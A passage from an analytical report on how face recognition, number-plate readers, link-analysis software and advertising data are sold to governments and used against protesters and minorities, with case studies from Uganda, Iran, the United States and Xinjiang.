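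The economists also compared how many of these countries became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 that imported more during unrest, one did, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With so few countries, different outcomes in just two of them could remove most of the gap.

### How police contracts at home help exporters

Economists have long argued that a country tends to export what its own customers buy in bulk, because companies can recover their development costs and improve the product at home. They call this the home-market effect. China's police are a major customer of the country's face recognition companies, and they supply video as well as money. A company can train its software on police footage from street cameras, then use the improved software in a product for shops.

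*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compared police contracts by how much surveillance video each agency could collect. Companies with contracts from agencies that could collect more video later developed substantially more commercial software than companies with contracts from agencies that could collect less.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years these companies had produced about ten extra software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and about half of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to begin exporting. They had not been outpacing other companies before they won the contracts.

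Police contracts also led to about ten more products than contracts from other government bodies in the same places. That gap fell to about four when the economists adjusted for contract value and company size. They consider this adjustment too strict, because a large contract is one of the ways the police help a company, but the smaller gap suggests that money accounts for part of the effect and data for the rest. Police contracts in places without recent unrest also led to more commercial software, so a large police budget and plenty of footage may be enough to produce this effect, whatever the motive behind them.

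The Chinese state also subsidises AI companies and helps them recruit, so the home market is only part of the explanation. By 2022, Chinese companies' products were good enough to dominate NIST's face-recognition rankings, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022).

### Does China push or do buyers pull?

According to the supply account, Beijing promotes a model of political control and Chinese companies spread it abroad. CNAS (2021), a Washington think-tank, argues that these companies perfect their products by helping the party-state control people at home, then try to sell the products to new authoritarian states and fragile democracies. Feldstein's report also stresses supply, calling China a major driver of AI surveillance worldwide. More than half of the countries where he found Chinese surveillance AI had joined the Belt and Road Initiative,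 China's programme of overseas infrastructure projects. He suggested that Chinese loans might subsidise the purchases.

In *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports* (2020), the political scientist Sheena Greitens gives more weight to what buyers want. She found Chinese policing platforms in at least 80 countries. Countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt one, as were countries strategically important to Beijing. Officials in Kenya, Ecuador and Myanmar said they wanted to control crime and attract investment. A country's level of democracy made little difference, and the buyers included France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia.

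The two studies measure different things, so that last result doesn't contradict the 22-point tilt. Before any adjustment, Chinese companies made an average of 2.2 deals with each autocracy or weak democracy and 1.6 with each mature democracy. That difference is not large, and it becomes pronounced only when Beraja and colleagues adjust for countries' wealth. Chinese companies sell to all kinds of government, but they sell more to autocracies than those countries' wealth would predict.

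Individual deals often combine support from the exporter's government with demand from the buyer. During a state visit by Xi Jinping in 2018, the Philippines agreed that Huawei and a Chinese construction company would build a 12,000-camera system, which was meant to cut crime by 15 per cent and speed up emergency response by 25 per cent. A Chinese state bank was to lend about 94 per cent of the cost. Cheap credit doesn't seem to explain the wider pattern of exports, though, since Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese AI. They couldn't test whether Beijing subsidises the exporters themselves.

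If the unrest finding holds, it favours the demand account. Beijing doesn't decide when people protest in another country, so a sales campaign run from China would have no obvious reason to peak in years of unrest. China could be rushing to help friendly governments in trouble, but then its investment might be expected to rise too. Supply better explains why these governments buy from China in particular. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) similarly describes an interplay between Chinese strategy and local politics.

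### Huawei's cameras in Uganda

The Philippine project is a "safe city" package, Huawei's name for a police command centre and the software that feeds it. The software combines camera images, face and plate recognition, criminal records and other government databases. Huawei said in its 2018 annual report that its packages served over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions. Greitens suspects some exaggeration, since the company benefits from looking popular.

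Uganda hired Huawei in 2018 to install face recognition cameras in its major cities and on its highways, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University. The government paid at least $126 million. That was more than the combined 2020 budgets of the ministries for information technology and for science, according to a Quartz Africa report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

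*Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*, in the South China Morning Post, reports that police told Reuters the cameras would cut violent crime, while opposition leaders feared officers would use them against demonstrators. President Yoweri Museveni called the cameras "eyes, ears and a nose" against street crime, according to CBS News' *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse*. When the Kampala installation was about 85 per cent complete, police spokesman Fred Enanga confirmed that officers were using face recognition, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. He denied that police were using Huawei's technology to monitor opposition figures, according to BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper.

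On 18 and 19 November 2020, protests broke out after the arrest of Robert Kyagulanyi, the singer and presidential candidate known as Bobi Wine. *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020), in the Ugandan newspaper The Observer, reports that more than 70 people died. The police then confirmed to Quartz Africa that they had used images from the camera system to help track down more than 836 suspects, according to Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses*.

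This is stronger evidence than anything public about FindFace in Iran, because the police acknowledged using the system after a particular protest. But they acknowledged using images, and officers could have recognised some of the faces by eye.

The Observer couldn't reach Huawei's senior managers, but a Huawei official who wouldn't be named told the paper that the company's work stopped at installation. A source who knew about the police operations told Quartz Africa that Huawei staff were still installing an "integrated" system under a classified contract. If so, Huawei could have suspended that work when the police acknowledged what they were doing.

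### If one country refused to sell

The average autocracy or weak democracy in the trade data made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese companies, 0.8 with American companies and 5.5 with companies from elsewhere. If every American company had refused to sell and these governments had found no replacement, they would have lost about one deal in eleven. If every Chinese company had refused, about a quarter of the deals would have been affected. China was the largest exporter of smart-city systems, with 158 deals, and Germany was second, with 124.

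These figures overstate how many suppliers some buyers can choose from. Brookings (2022) notes that few states have leading companies in this market and calls China arguably the leading exporter of comprehensive systems. A government that wants a national command centre, with a loan to pay for it, may have few possible suppliers, while one that only wants matching software has many more. China could therefore do the most to hinder buyers of comprehensive systems by refusing to sell, but it seems the least likely exporter to refuse.

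Refusals by individual companies have had even less effect. Of the 23 American companies in the trade data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced restrictions on such sales, the earliest in 2018. Before 2018, US exports were skewed towards mature democracies by about 23 points. Over the whole period there is no such skew, so American sales to autocracies and weak democracies seem to have grown relative to sales to mature democracies after the restrictions began.

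A refusal could still delay a purchase while the buyer looks for another supplier. The delay would matter to a government that tries to buy face recognition only when protests begin. Uganda signed its contract two years before the November protests, so it would have had plenty of time to find another supplier.

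## Number-plate readers: from traffic fines to dress-code enforcement

Huawei's police packages read number plates as well as faces. Plates are much easier to match to a person because road authorities design them to be legible at speed, each one is unique, and the state already keeps a record of its owner. Iran has used its ownership records to punish women for uncovered hair on a larger scale than anyone has shown for face recognition there.

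### From a photograph to a travel history

In automatic number-plate recognition (ANPR), a camera photographs each passing vehicle with a very short exposure, often using an infrared flash. Plates reflect light back towards its source, so the flash makes them stand out even at night. Software finds the plate in the picture, straightens it, reads the characters, and adds the time and the camera's location. The system can then look up the owner in the vehicle register, check the plate against a list of wanted vehicles and alert an officer to a match, or just store the record.

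Number-plate software that reads each character correctly 99.5 per cent of the time will misread about 4 per cent of eight-character plates. Some of the misread numbers match no vehicle, but others match somebody else's. A traffic authority can catch most of these mistakes by having a person check the photograph before it sends a fine.

Storing number plates matters more than reading them, because an alert concerns only vehicles that the police already want, while a stored log lets them investigate people whom nobody suspected at the time. The log also takes up little disk space. A record without its picture needs around 50 bytes, so a country that logs ten million sightings a day would fill less than 200 gigabytes in a year.

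Suppose that two cameras record the same car six times in a fortnight:

| Day | Time | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 07:41 | Bridge, towards the city centre |
| Monday | 17:52 | Bridge, away from the centre |
| Wednesday | 07:44 | Bridge, towards the centre |
| Thursday | 18:28 | Side street beside a lawyer's office |
| Tuesday | 07:39 | Bridge, towards the centre |
| Thursday | 18:31 | Side street beside a lawyer's office |

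The driver probably lives across the bridge, works in the centre and visits the side street on Thursday evenings. An officer who wants to stop the car can use this pattern to choose where to wait.

The officer can also look for other people who come on Thursdays. Suppose 400 passing cars have no connection with the lawyer, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of returning in the same half-hour in any later week. About 20 of these cars would still be on the list after two weeks and one after three, alongside everyone who comes regularly, including neighbours and commuters. The search therefore lists innocent people as suspects. The operator can find vehicles that travel together by searching for pairs of plates that pass several cameras within seconds of each other.

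A traffic authority needs hardly any of the history that number-plate readers collect, since it can issue a speeding fine from a single record. If it deleted every sighting that didn't involve an offence, it could still fine drivers, but the log would lose most of its value to the police for surveillance.

### Iran's traffic cameras and the first million messages

Iranian police were using traffic cameras against protesters years before the dress-code campaign. *Caught on camera*, an article by Booth and Shams for the Dutch research group SOMO, describes how Tehran's police published pictures of students during the protests of winter 2017–18 and asked the public to identify them. The pictures came from cameras outside the University of Tehran that the government had said were only for traffic control. Police then arrested Leila Hosseinzadeh, a student leader, and a court sentenced her to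 30 months in prison for collusion against national security and another 12 for propaganda.

That method relied on people recognising faces. Plates became useful in November 2019, when drivers protesting against a rise in fuel prices switched off their engines in the middle of the road. President Hassan Rouhani said on state television that the government had enough cameras "to identify cars, their registration numbers and their drivers".

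In April 2023 Iran's police chief, Ahmad-Reza Radan, announced that cameras would identify women who defied the dress code. The police would warn each woman and then refer her to the courts, according to JURIST's *Iran announces public surveillance to enforce religious dress code* (2023). A police representative later told the Fars news agency that women in cars would receive a text message for the first violation, have the vehicle confiscated for the second and be referred to court for the third, The National (2023) reported.

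The same official said that the police had sent more than 991,000 warnings. Amnesty International collected the other official figures for the two months to 14 June 2023: 133,174 messages ordering owners to take their vehicles off the road for a set period, 2,000 confiscated cars and more than 4,000 "repeat offenders" referred to the judiciary. Blout, a historian of Iranian media, gives the period as three months, but two months fits better with a campaign that Radan announced in April. All these figures may be inflated, because they come from the authorities, who wanted women to believe that the cameras missed nothing.

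If the figures are roughly right, the police sent about 16,500 warnings a day and confiscated one car for every 500 warnings. They referred two people to court for every car they confiscated, although confiscation was supposed to come first. In most cases, the second penalty may have been an order to take the car off the road. Such an order takes little work for the police, because the owner parks her own car. A woman in Isfahan province who had to leave her car parked for 15 days told Amnesty International that the authorities wanted to appear to be moving away from violence while "carrying out these actions discreetly".

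The vehicle register links a plate to the car's owner but doesn't show who was inside. Blout quotes a message to a driver for Snapp, an Iranian ride-hailing service, that gave the square, date and minute (10:02) at which someone in the car had been unveiled. The driver would lose the car for 15 days after another violation. Many Snapp drivers now refuse to pick up unveiled women. The police don't have to identify passengers because they have in effect made car owners responsible for what their passengers wear.

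### Who decides that a scarf is missing

A plate reader can't detect how anyone is dressed, so a person or a second program has to classify the picture. Holistic Resilience found that Iran's software had persistent trouble detecting whether a woman was veiled, and concluded that the decision still depends on human judgement or rigid visual rules.

The published figures, including the million messages, are compatible with software reading the plates and people making every judgement about dress. Suppose that one picture in 50 shows a violation and that a reviewer needs ten seconds for each picture. To find 16,500 violations a day, reviewers would have to look at 825,000 pictures, which would take about 290 people working eight-hour shifts. A national police force could manage that. It would need far fewer reviewers if the software first discarded pictures of empty passenger seats, or if officers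 in the street noted the plates themselves.

The National reported that men told the BBC they had received messages telling them to "cover up", along with inaccurate reports of where their vehicles had been. A wrong location suggests a misread plate or a false report. A man can also be messaged correctly under the system's rules, if a woman was unveiled in a car he owns. The recipient usually can't tell which happened.

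### The reporting app and the linked databases

The police can also send these warnings without a camera, through the Nazer reporting app. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes the app's users as police officers and "vetted individuals". Each report flags the vehicle to the police, who threaten in the text message to impound it if the owner ignores the warning. An update in September 2024 extended reporting to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

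According to Holistic Resilience, the linked databases include Shahkar, which connects SIM cards to national identity numbers, and Hamta, which registers handsets. The system probably reaches the owner's phone by matching the plate to its owner, the owner to an identity number, and that number to a SIM card, though the published accounts don't confirm which database handles each step.

Police in Isfahan have used IMSI-catchers to identify pedestrians through the phones most of them carry. These devices imitate a mobile-phone mast and collect the identifiers of nearby phones, which an operator must then look up in the same databases to link them to people. Blout opens her account with a woman, a composite of two cases, who receives a warning within fifteen minutes of crossing a square in the city.

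The police are also gaining access to more cameras. Shops and restaurants that want a business licence must install approved cameras and register them with a system called Septam, which gives the police access to the recordings, according to *Iran Rapidly Expands Surveillance Camera Network Across Cities* (Mahamad, 2025). Since May 2025, building rules have required cameras in the entrances and car parks of buildings with four or more units, along with long-term storage and plate recognition. Developers who ignore the rules can't easily get a completion certificate. During the war with Israel that June, members of the Basij, a pro-government militia, entered homes and businesses to "inspect private cameras" and took away hard drives.

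### Enforcement from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 the police began the Noor plan, a nationwide operation that put officers back on the streets. One human rights organisation counted at least 618 arrests of women under the plan that year. In the second half of 2024 courts increasingly summoned women over the dress code and sometimes convicted them on evidence such as "pictures submitted by the police". The UN investigators who reported this don't say whether traffic cameras took the pictures. The courts fined most of the women, but some imposed flogging.

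Parliament also passed a "hijab and chastity" law that would oblige public bodies, businesses and individuals to give the police access to their camera footage. The Supreme National Security Council suspended it in December 2024, the day after it was due to take effect, and the UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) still described it as unimplemented in March 2026. Holistic Resilience incorrectly writes as if the law were in force. The plate campaign never depended on this law, which parliament passed well after the campaign began.

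Enforcement has since eased for political reasons. The Korea Times' *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, describes women in Tehran sitting bareheaded at pavement cafés and visiting government offices without a scarf. Hard-liners want a clampdown, but senior leaders fear provoking protests in wartime. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* also finds that the patrols have largely vanished, though the law remains. The change may not last. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* describes a new "moral security" court in Tehran and a renewed morality police presence.

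None of these accounts suggests that the cameras or databases stopped working. So many women went out unveiled that punishing them all became dangerous for the government. It could quickly resume the messages if its leaders judged the risk acceptable.

### Bosch and Milestone

In August 2023 the German broadcaster ARD reported that cameras made by the engineering company Bosch were in use in Iran. Bosch told ARD it had sold 8,000 security cameras there between 2016 and 2018 (Weinthal 2023, *Iran Bought Spy Tech From German, Chinese And Other Firms*), though Privacy International's *German cameras power Iranian hijab enforcement* dates the sales to 2015–2017. The 2015 nuclear deal had reopened Iran to Western companies. Bosch said its cameras couldn't perform fully automatic face recognition, but accepted that the Iranian state could use software from elsewhere on the images.

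The reply does little to settle whether the cameras helped enforce the dress code, because the text messages depended on reading number plates. Any camera with a sharp enough picture can be used for this, and the plate-reading software can run on a separate computer. Software to connect the cameras was also available. The Danish company Milestone Systems confirmed that it had sold its video-management program, XProtect, to Iran until 2019. XProtect works with cameras from many manufacturers, including Bosch.

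Bosch has admitted selling the 8,000 cameras. The claim that they watch for unveiled women comes from Iranian activists, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It is plausible, since so many cameras were presumably put to use, but the published accounts don't link any warning or confiscation to a Bosch device or show that any of the cameras read plates.

ARD also obtained a document about a training course in Tehran in 2017. According to Iran International, the course covered "facial recognition, face detection, and intelligent tracking", and the teacher was allegedly a distribution director from Bosch's Middle East division. Bosch denies that an employee took part. If the document is accurate, the company knew that Iranian customers were interested in identifying people, regardless of what its cameras could do on their own.

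Bosch could have refused the sale. Iran had crushed mass protests in 2009, so any seller of street cameras had reason to expect that the police would use them against demonstrators. It was much harder to predict that the police would use them to send text messages about headscarves. The state body that sets cultural policy first stressed modern technology in dress-code enforcement in 2019, after Bosch's sales had ended, and the police announced the camera campaign in 2023.

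Booth and Shams argue that companies should investigate what happens to their products after the sale and stop selling where they can't prevent abuse. Bosch would have had to find out who would operate the cameras, and the published accounts don't name the end users. Weinthal writes, without citing a licence, that Germany's export-control agency approved the sale. Ordinary cameras often don't need a licence, and if these didn't, no German official would have had to decide whether to allow the sale.

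### Tiandy

The Chinese camera maker Tiandy had much more warning. The United States put it on the Entity List in December 2022 for supplying video surveillance equipment to Iran, and the EU sanctioned its Iranian representative the following month. The Council on Foreign Relations credits press coverage with helping to bring about the American listing. The listing restricts what American companies may sell to Tiandy but doesn't prevent Tiandy from selling to Iran.

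Three years later, Tehran's city government was trying to buy €400 million worth of cameras and other equipment from Tiandy, Mahamad reports. The plan became public only because two council members objected. The documents show that the city wanted the equipment but don't prove that Tiandy delivered it. As with Bosch, nobody has publicly linked a particular Tiandy camera to a particular penalty.

The planned purchase would cost about 5,000 times as much as the FindFace licence that BPO bought in 2020. Refusing to supply cameras might therefore hurt Tehran more than refusing to supply software, if the city had no other supplier. But Holistic Resilience lists Hikvision, Dahua and Uniview among the other Chinese companies with representatives in Iran. Chinese cameras also reach the country through local intermediaries and resellers, according to the Lowy Institute, so a manufacturer's refusal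 might not keep its own products out. Foreign camera companies also don't control the vehicle register or the records that link owners to their phones.

### Uganda's tracking plates

In 2021 Uganda's government signed an agreement with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, for number plates that contain electronic trackers, and began introducing them in November 2023. Officials presented the scheme as a response to violent crime. Human Rights Watch warned that it would let the government follow vehicles in real time.

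A tracker follows a car between cameras, so an operator doesn't have to reconstruct its route from a few sightings. The government asked for a tracking system and the Russian company agreed to supply one, so this isn't a case of repurposing. The company knew what the system would do and could have refused. But the warning is about what the system makes possible, which makes it weaker evidence of abuse than Iran's record of messages and confiscated cars.

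### Flock Safety and searches without exports

An agency that can search someone else's plate records doesn't need to buy cameras. The American company Flock Safety leases plate-reading cameras to police forces, towns and housing associations, and stores the records on its own system. A police force can give forces elsewhere access to its records, so an officer in one state can search plate records from another.

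In May 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that an officer in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. Some of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records that emerged in October showed that his deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

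404 Media also found that local officers were running searches on behalf of federal immigration authorities that had no contract with Flock. In August 2025, Illinois officials announced that the federal agency Customs and Border Protection had been able to search the state's camera data. Flock acknowledged a pilot programme with federal agencies and paused it.

Flock generally responds that its customers own their data and control who can search it. This is partly right, since the Texas search could reach other forces' cameras only if those forces had allowed sharing. But Flock designed the sharing system and hosts the log where officers give a reason for each search, and the Texas officer's entry mentioned the abortion. Bosch had no similar way to see what happened to its cameras after 2018, and it could not switch them off.

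Flock can therefore easily revoke access, as it showed in August when it paused the federal agencies' own access after officials complained. But a local officer with a valid account could still run a search for a federal colleague and enter a reason as vague as "investigation".

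## Link-analysis and risk-scoring software: from IBM's i2 to Xinjiang

A search of Flock's records returns sightings of one car. Police who also hold phone records, hotel bookings and family registers can look for everyone connected with the driver. Companies sell link-analysis software for this, and police in Xinjiang used it alongside risk scores to decide whom to detain. Some of their software was derived from IBM's i2, which the company Landasoft had copied.

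### From separate records to a web of contacts

The software first identifies which records refer to the same person. One file might list a Li Wei with a phone number, and another might list an L. Wei with the same number and a car. The program compares names, birth dates and numbers, and merges the records if enough of them match. If it merges the records of two different people, one person's history is attributed to the other.

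Officials in Xinjiang could avoid much of this problem by tying records to the national identity number. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes a Xinjiang police app that a security company reverse-engineered in 2018. Officers used it to record details such as a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car, all linked to that number.

The merged records form a graph, in which each person, phone, car or address is a point and each recorded connection is a line between two points. An analyst can run two main kinds of search. A path search starts from one person and lists everyone one line away, then everyone one line from those people, and so on until it reaches the target. A cluster search looks for groups with many lines between their members and few to anyone else, such as a family or a congregation.

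A long path between two people means very little. If everyone has 50 contacts and none of them overlap, two steps reach 2,500 people and three steps reach 125,000. Real contacts overlap heavily, but three steps from one suspect can still include much of a town. A phone record also shows only that two people spoke, so a suspect's landlord can look just like an accomplice until somebody checks.

Police can target someone who has done nothing because of a short chain of contacts. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), based on a leaked police database from Xinjiang's capital, Ürümqi, describes an order to investigate a WeChat group that offered free travel. Many of its 200 or so members had relatives in detention. Officers rounded up one Uyghur man who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that they had no suspicion of him, but they still confiscated his phone, and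 local officials were to watch his household. The apparent reason was that five months earlier his eldest sister had invited another couple to an online religious discussion group, which put him two steps away from that group.

### Scoring people out of 100

Kang reports that administrators in Xinjiang sorted people into high, medium and low risk, often using a score out of 100. They deducted points for traits such as having a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or simply being Uyghur. The arithmetic is:

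score = 100 − the sum of all deductions

The table compares two 30-year-old men who differ only in ethnicity. The point values, the cut-offs and the deduction for calls abroad are all invented for illustration.

| | Han Chinese man | Uyghur man |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 100 | 100 |
| Aged 15 to 55 | −10 | −10 |
| Has a beard | −15 | −15 |
| Makes phone calls abroad | −10 | −10 |
| Is Uyghur | 0 | −15 |
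| Final score | 65 | 50 |
| Category (80 or more is low risk, 60 to 79 medium, under 60 high) | Medium | High |

With these numbers, a Uyghur man becomes high-risk once his other deductions exceed 25 points, compared with 40 for a Han man. If both men shaved and stopped calling abroad, the Han man would score 90 and count as low-risk. The Uyghur man would score 75 and count as medium-risk, and he could do nothing to become low-risk before he turned 56.

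Removing the deduction for ethnicity wouldn't make such a system neutral, because the other deductions can fall mostly on the same people. Human Rights Watch found that most of the behaviour the police app treated as suspicious, such as using too much electricity, had no explicit connection with ethnicity or religion. But the app also targeted people with foreign links, and many Uyghurs and Kazakhs have family across the border. The Ürümqi database was more direct, since according to The Intercept it had a search marker that grouped Uyghurs with terrorists and ex-convicts, and no marker for Han Chinese.

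If administrators deduct points for having a detained relative, link analysis allows each detention to lower the scores of a whole family, and some of its members become the next candidates for detention. It isn't clear whether the Xinjiang scores included such a deduction, but police at checkpoints treated detainees' relatives as a category of people to stop.

People did much of this work. In Kang's account, the software compiled a file on each person and added tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, calculated the scores and decided whom to detain. Six former officers and administrators also described arrest quotas. A quota gives officials a reason to move the cut-off until the list has enough names.

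### From i2 to Landasoft

The British company i2 made a program of the same name, which detectives used to chart the people, phones and bank accounts in a case, usually starting with a crime and working outwards. After the 2009 riots, officials in Xinjiang wanted something much broader. Three engineers who then worked for the regional government told Kang that officials blamed the police for failing to identify suspected separatists and extremists beforehand. The police databases already ran on American software but were not connected. The government began to merge them with records from banks, railways and phone companies, and demanded full information on every suspicious person's relatives, three generations back.

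This work was under way when IBM bought i2 in 2011 and made Landasoft a reseller. IBM advertised that the program could analyse Chinese social media. Reporters traced IBM's dealings with Landasoft and its affiliates back to the 2000s.

IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, but it continued to seek police customers in China outside Xinjiang and Tibet. The Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation* reports that IBM held a conference in Beijing in 2018 to promote i2. An IBM presentation, apparently from the same year, named the internet police in Shanghai and Guangzhou as users.

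Landasoft had its own version ready within 16 months of the break. Its staff had adapted the program for the Chinese market but kept i2's proprietary system for displaying data. The published reports don't establish whether they took IBM's code or rebuilt its features. If they took code, IBM might have had a copyright claim, but it would probably have needed a Chinese court to rule against a police supplier.

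Landasoft's software became part of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, which gathered data on Xinjiang's residents and sent officers lists of people to investigate. Accounts differ on how large a part it played. Kang writes that Landasoft's software powered the platform. Human Rights Watch found procurement notices naming a different supplier, a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC, and traced the police app to another CETC company. The Intercept links the Ürümqi database to a Landasoft product called iTap and treats the IJOP as a separate government system that exchanged data with it. All three could be right if CETC was the main contractor and Landasoft supplied the program that officials used to search and display the data. In that case, i2 was the model for an important component of the platform, but not for all of it.

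Human Rights Watch also found that much of the system seemed to run on simple rules. If the driver of a car was not its registered owner, for example, the system prompted officers to investigate the driver. The researchers saw only the app, so the central system may have done more advanced analysis. A competent team could have written these simple rules without seeing i2, but copying it probably saved Landasoft years of work on merging and displaying records, which mattered because the government wanted the system quickly.

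### What the platform did

In one week in 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, about one in every 530 of the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. The authorities detained most of those flagged. Leaked messages show that officials tagged hundreds of thousands of people as "untrustworthy". *How China Targets Uighurs One by One for Using a Mobile App*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, draws on four internal IJOP bulletins, so Landasoft's emails are not the only evidence of how police used the platform.

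Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom the authorities had put in charge of her apartment building, saw Landasoft's program running in a district office in May 2017. An official clicked a button marked "Push Alert", the screen filled with names, and the official explained that these people would be detained and interrogated. Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist, was on the IJOP's list in February 2018 because she had visited her parents in Kazakhstan. Police made her sign a confession and took her to a camp. This evidence is much firmer than that for FindFace in Iran, because witnesses connect the software's lists directly to detentions.

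The system also made mistakes. Landasoft's emails show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people the system had categorised as high-risk could be released. A former police officer who checked identity cards found that cameras often misidentified people. Nureli Abliz, one of the government engineers, said that superiors nevertheless told officers that "computers cannot lie". Officers who let a flagged person go also took a personal risk, because the platform flagged police officers too.

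### The investigation and the companies' replies

*How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) describes three years of reporting. Yael Grauer, a freelance journalist, obtained more than 20,000 Landasoft emails and a large database through an intermediary. A whistleblower took thousands of pages of classified blueprints and accounts out of China. The magazine ChinaFile supplied over 4,000 procurement bids.

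The reporters checked phone numbers and other details in the emails against public records, and three outside experts judged the classified documents authentic. Chinese corporate records separately confirm that Landasoft was an IBM reseller. The claim that Landasoft copied i2 rests mainly on the company's own emails, which are good evidence because employees had little reason to mislead each other about where their product came from. The emails are weaker evidence about IBM, whose managers may not have known what a reseller was telling its customers.

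IBM says it has no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau and wasn't aware of any dealings between Landasoft and the bureau. If that is true, IBM licensed a company to sell policing software in China without finding out which police forces were buying it.

IBM had a more direct role in its work with Huadi, a state-owned subsidiary of China's largest missile contractor. The blueprints show that in 2009 the two companies worked on the second phase of the Golden Shield, the national police computing programme that also led to a lawsuit against Cisco. They also designed intelligence systems for the military and the Ministry of State Security, and built the national fingerprint database. One Huadi blueprint included the phrase "Consolidate Communist Party rule".

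IBM replied that any misuse today "was not contemplated by IBM decades ago", and that it never sold the Chinese government fingerprinting products in violation of US law. The blueprint doesn't prove that anyone at IBM read that phrase. But a company that helps design a counterterrorism system for a secret police force knows who will use it, so this was hardly repurposing. IBM suspended its business with Huadi in 2019, ten years after the design work.

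Dell advertised in 2016 that its services helped China's internet police in "cracking down on rumormongers". It held an industry summit in Ürümqi in 2019, when the mass detentions were well under way.

Nvidia and Intel worked less directly with the police. They helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to camera systems, including some used in Xinjiang and Tibet. Intel also worked with Hisign, a fingerprint company that sold to Xinjiang's police, on a reader that they tested with a city police bureau. Intel says it has had no technical engagement with Hisign since 2024 and would "act swiftly" on credible evidence of misuse. Nvidia says it doesn't make surveillance systems or work with Chinese police. It didn't address its own older post about a police institute that used its chips for surveillance research.

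Most of the companies that replied said they had obeyed US export law. That may well be true, since the Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP's investigation* notes that the US ban on police equipment exports after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre doesn't cover general-use products.

### American technology after 2019

Once Landasoft had copied i2, IBM could no longer cut off its access to the technology. To prevent the copying, IBM would probably have had to turn Landasoft down in 2011 or keep i2 on IBM's own servers, an arrangement Chinese police would have been unlikely to accept.

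Kang found that the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, when many companies pulled back at once. Nvidia and Intel ended partnerships with China's two largest surveillance companies that year. But the detention campaign had begun in late 2016, so these decisions came too late for the people whom the IJOP flagged in its first two years. An earlier refusal to sell might have caused Landasoft some trouble even after it had copied i2, because it was still buying software from Pivotal, an American cloud company, during the crackdown.

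Other evidence suggests that the slowdown was uneven. Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens* (November 2022) describes transfers to Chinese police as increasingly regular, especially of DNA equipment. The article summarises Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, which found that police bodies sometimes chose American products because they outperformed Chinese ones. Thermo Fisher, which makes DNA kits, stopped selling in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024, but was still promoting kits to police elsewhere in China in 2025.

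Neither side gives yearly totals, so the size of the slowdown is hard to judge. Companies probably gave up prominent partnerships while ordinary goods kept arriving through distributors. Radio Free Asia's *US tech products enable Chinese surveillance in Xinjiang, researchers find* reported in 2021 that sales through third parties and subsidiaries made it harder for American companies to check on customers. Refusing to sell can still hamper the police when they need a steady supply of something that Chinese companies make less well, such as advanced chips or DNA equipment, but it has far less effect on software that a local company has already copied.

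The most recent evidence comes from *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study of 346,298 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong for the Washington research group C4ADS. It concludes that sanctions on named foreign manufacturers can achieve less and less as China's own surveillance industry grows. According to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), the Xinjiang records begin only in September 2020, so they can be used to identify the region's suppliers after the slowdown but not to measure the slowdown itself.

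Introvigne (2026) explains in *The Paper Trail of Repression* how C4ADS searched the records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition", and flagged any contract that contained at least two. It flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, 55 of which listed a police bureau as the buyer. The real number of police contracts may be much higher, because the authorities may not publish the most sensitive ones.

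Foreign companies still appear in the records. A subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for fingerprint and palm-print systems for Hong Kong's police. But most projects rely on Chinese distributors, and Kondi recommends measures against distributors and end users as well as manufacturers. That would be laborious in Xinjiang, where the three leading suppliers had 14, 10 and 7 of the flagged contracts, or about 8 per cent in total. If a government sanctioned all three, the police could still buy from many others.

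## Advertising data sold to governments as location tracking

Officials in Xinjiang could make banks and phone companies hand over their records. A government that lacks such powers, or wants to follow someone abroad, can buy a location history instead. Phone apps collect these histories for advertisers, brokers resell them, and a few companies turn them into searchable maps for police and intelligence agencies. In November 2026 Bloomberg identified customers of one such product, Webloc, in at least eight countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Mackay 2026, *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System*).

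### From an app to an agency

Android phones and iPhones each have an advertising identifier, a long string of letters and digits that apps can read. It contains no name, and the owner can reset it. Advertisers use it to recognise the same phone in different apps.

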